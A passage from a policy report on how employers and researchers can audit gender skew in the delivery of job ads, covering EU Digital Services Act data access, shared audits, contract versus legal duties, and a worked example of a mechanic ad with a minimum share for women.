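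The same precaution would help with advertisers' reports, and Imana and colleagues recommend it for checks on VRS. Cost figures and counts of people would expose tactics such as levelling down, but only if the platform reported them accurately.

### What has the Digital Services Act delivered?

The EU already has a legal route to some of this information. Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can ask the largest platforms for public data, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) gives the example of exposure logs, which record what users were shown. Such logs could show who saw job ads across thousands of campaigns.

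Applications for non-public data opened on 28 October 2025. Regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, some about advertising transparency, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. So after more than ten months, this route had produced no data on ad delivery.

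Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on the first day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania. *If at first you don't succeed* describes their rejection in February 2026. Their team failed five of the seven criteria, including proof that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

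That one regulator does much of the work. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Applicants also have to guess what data platforms hold because, according to Bruns, the data catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial.

The route to public data works better, but results vary by platform. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that the Commission fined X and in July 2026 accepted its plan to improve transparency and researchers' access, with six months to carry it out.

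The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks and have independent auditors check their compliance every year. These reports are public, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of them. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) notes that little research has examined how the auditors assess algorithms, so a clean audit is weak evidence that mechanic ads reach women.

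### Could a garage rely on someone else's audit?

A garage can't apply for the data itself. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They must also publish their results free of charge, so the garage could read them.

Shared audits would also spread the cost. Imana and colleagues mention that one study of how Facebook delivers political ads cost up to $13,000. If the 500 members of a trade association split an audit at that price evenly, each would pay $26. For hiring tools, New York City already accepts bias audits that pool data from several employers.

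The garage could learn from a shared audit that ads for mechanics on a certain platform usually reach few women, and perhaps which goals or pictures make this worse. It couldn't learn what happened to its own ad, because that would depend on the ad's picture, budget and local rivals. The garage would still need its own report, much as hospitals need local tests of the sepsis model, but it wouldn't have to design an experiment to interpret the report.

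### Contract terms or legal duties?

Large buyers can negotiate some of these measures. A hospital group could refuse to buy a model unless the vendor agrees to give notice of updates, and a public agency could demand better data from its marketing contractor. Buyers can also tailor a contract to their needs without waiting for new legislation.

A garage has no such influence, because a platform loses almost nothing if the garage advertises elsewhere. Contracts would therefore give the best information to companies that can already afford experts. Some employers may not ask for this information, since a report showing a skewed audience could help someone sue them.

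If the law required the provider to report, every customer would get the report, including those that would rather not know. The provider would build it once and spread the cost across all advertisers. The DSA backs its duties with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers.

Legal duties have weaknesses too. As happened with Article 40, a right to data can exist for months before anyone gets any. The DSA's strictest rules cover only services used by at least 10% of the EU's population, which leaves out most vendors of hiring tools and hospital models. Peers also notes that courts haven't settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA themselves, so a garage that was refused a report might have to wait for a regulator to act.

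For job ads in the EU, using the AI Act may be quicker than passing a new law. The Commission could state in its forthcoming guidelines on providers' existing duties that a job-ad system should show each employer its eligible audience. A duty to offer minimum shares or switch off predictions would probably need new legislation. Contracts would still be useful for details that differ between buyers, such as how long a hospital may keep an old model.

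### The mechanic ad again

The employer at the start of this report opened its mechanic ad to all adults, but its audience was 96% men. Suppose its platform now offers a baseline report, a comparison run and a minimum share for each group. The other figures in this example are invented.

After the ad has reached 1,000 people, the report shows that 960 were men and 40 were women. It also shows that women make up 44% of the eligible audience, so balanced delivery would have reached about 440 women. With that baseline, the employer doesn't have to guess whether the gap arose because more men were online that week.

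The platform also showed the ad to 200 people with its predictions switched off, and 118 of them (59%) were men. Chance could move that figure by about 7 points either way, so it is consistent with the eligible audience's 56% but far from 96%. The predictions therefore caused most of the skew. Rival bids seem to matter little, which suggests that reaching more women won't cost much more.

The employer sets a minimum of 40% women and spends another $208. Reaching 1,000 men costs $20 and reaching 1,000 women costs $22. As in the earlier example, 2% of men and 1.5% of women click.

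| | No minimum | At least 40% women |
|---|---|---|
| Men reached | 9,940 | 6,000 |
| Women reached | 410 | 4,000 |
| Clicks from men | 199 | 120 |
| Clicks from women | 6 | 60 |

The ad reaches about 350 fewer people and gets 25 fewer clicks, but ten times as many clicks come from women. The employer can now use figures for its own campaign to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.
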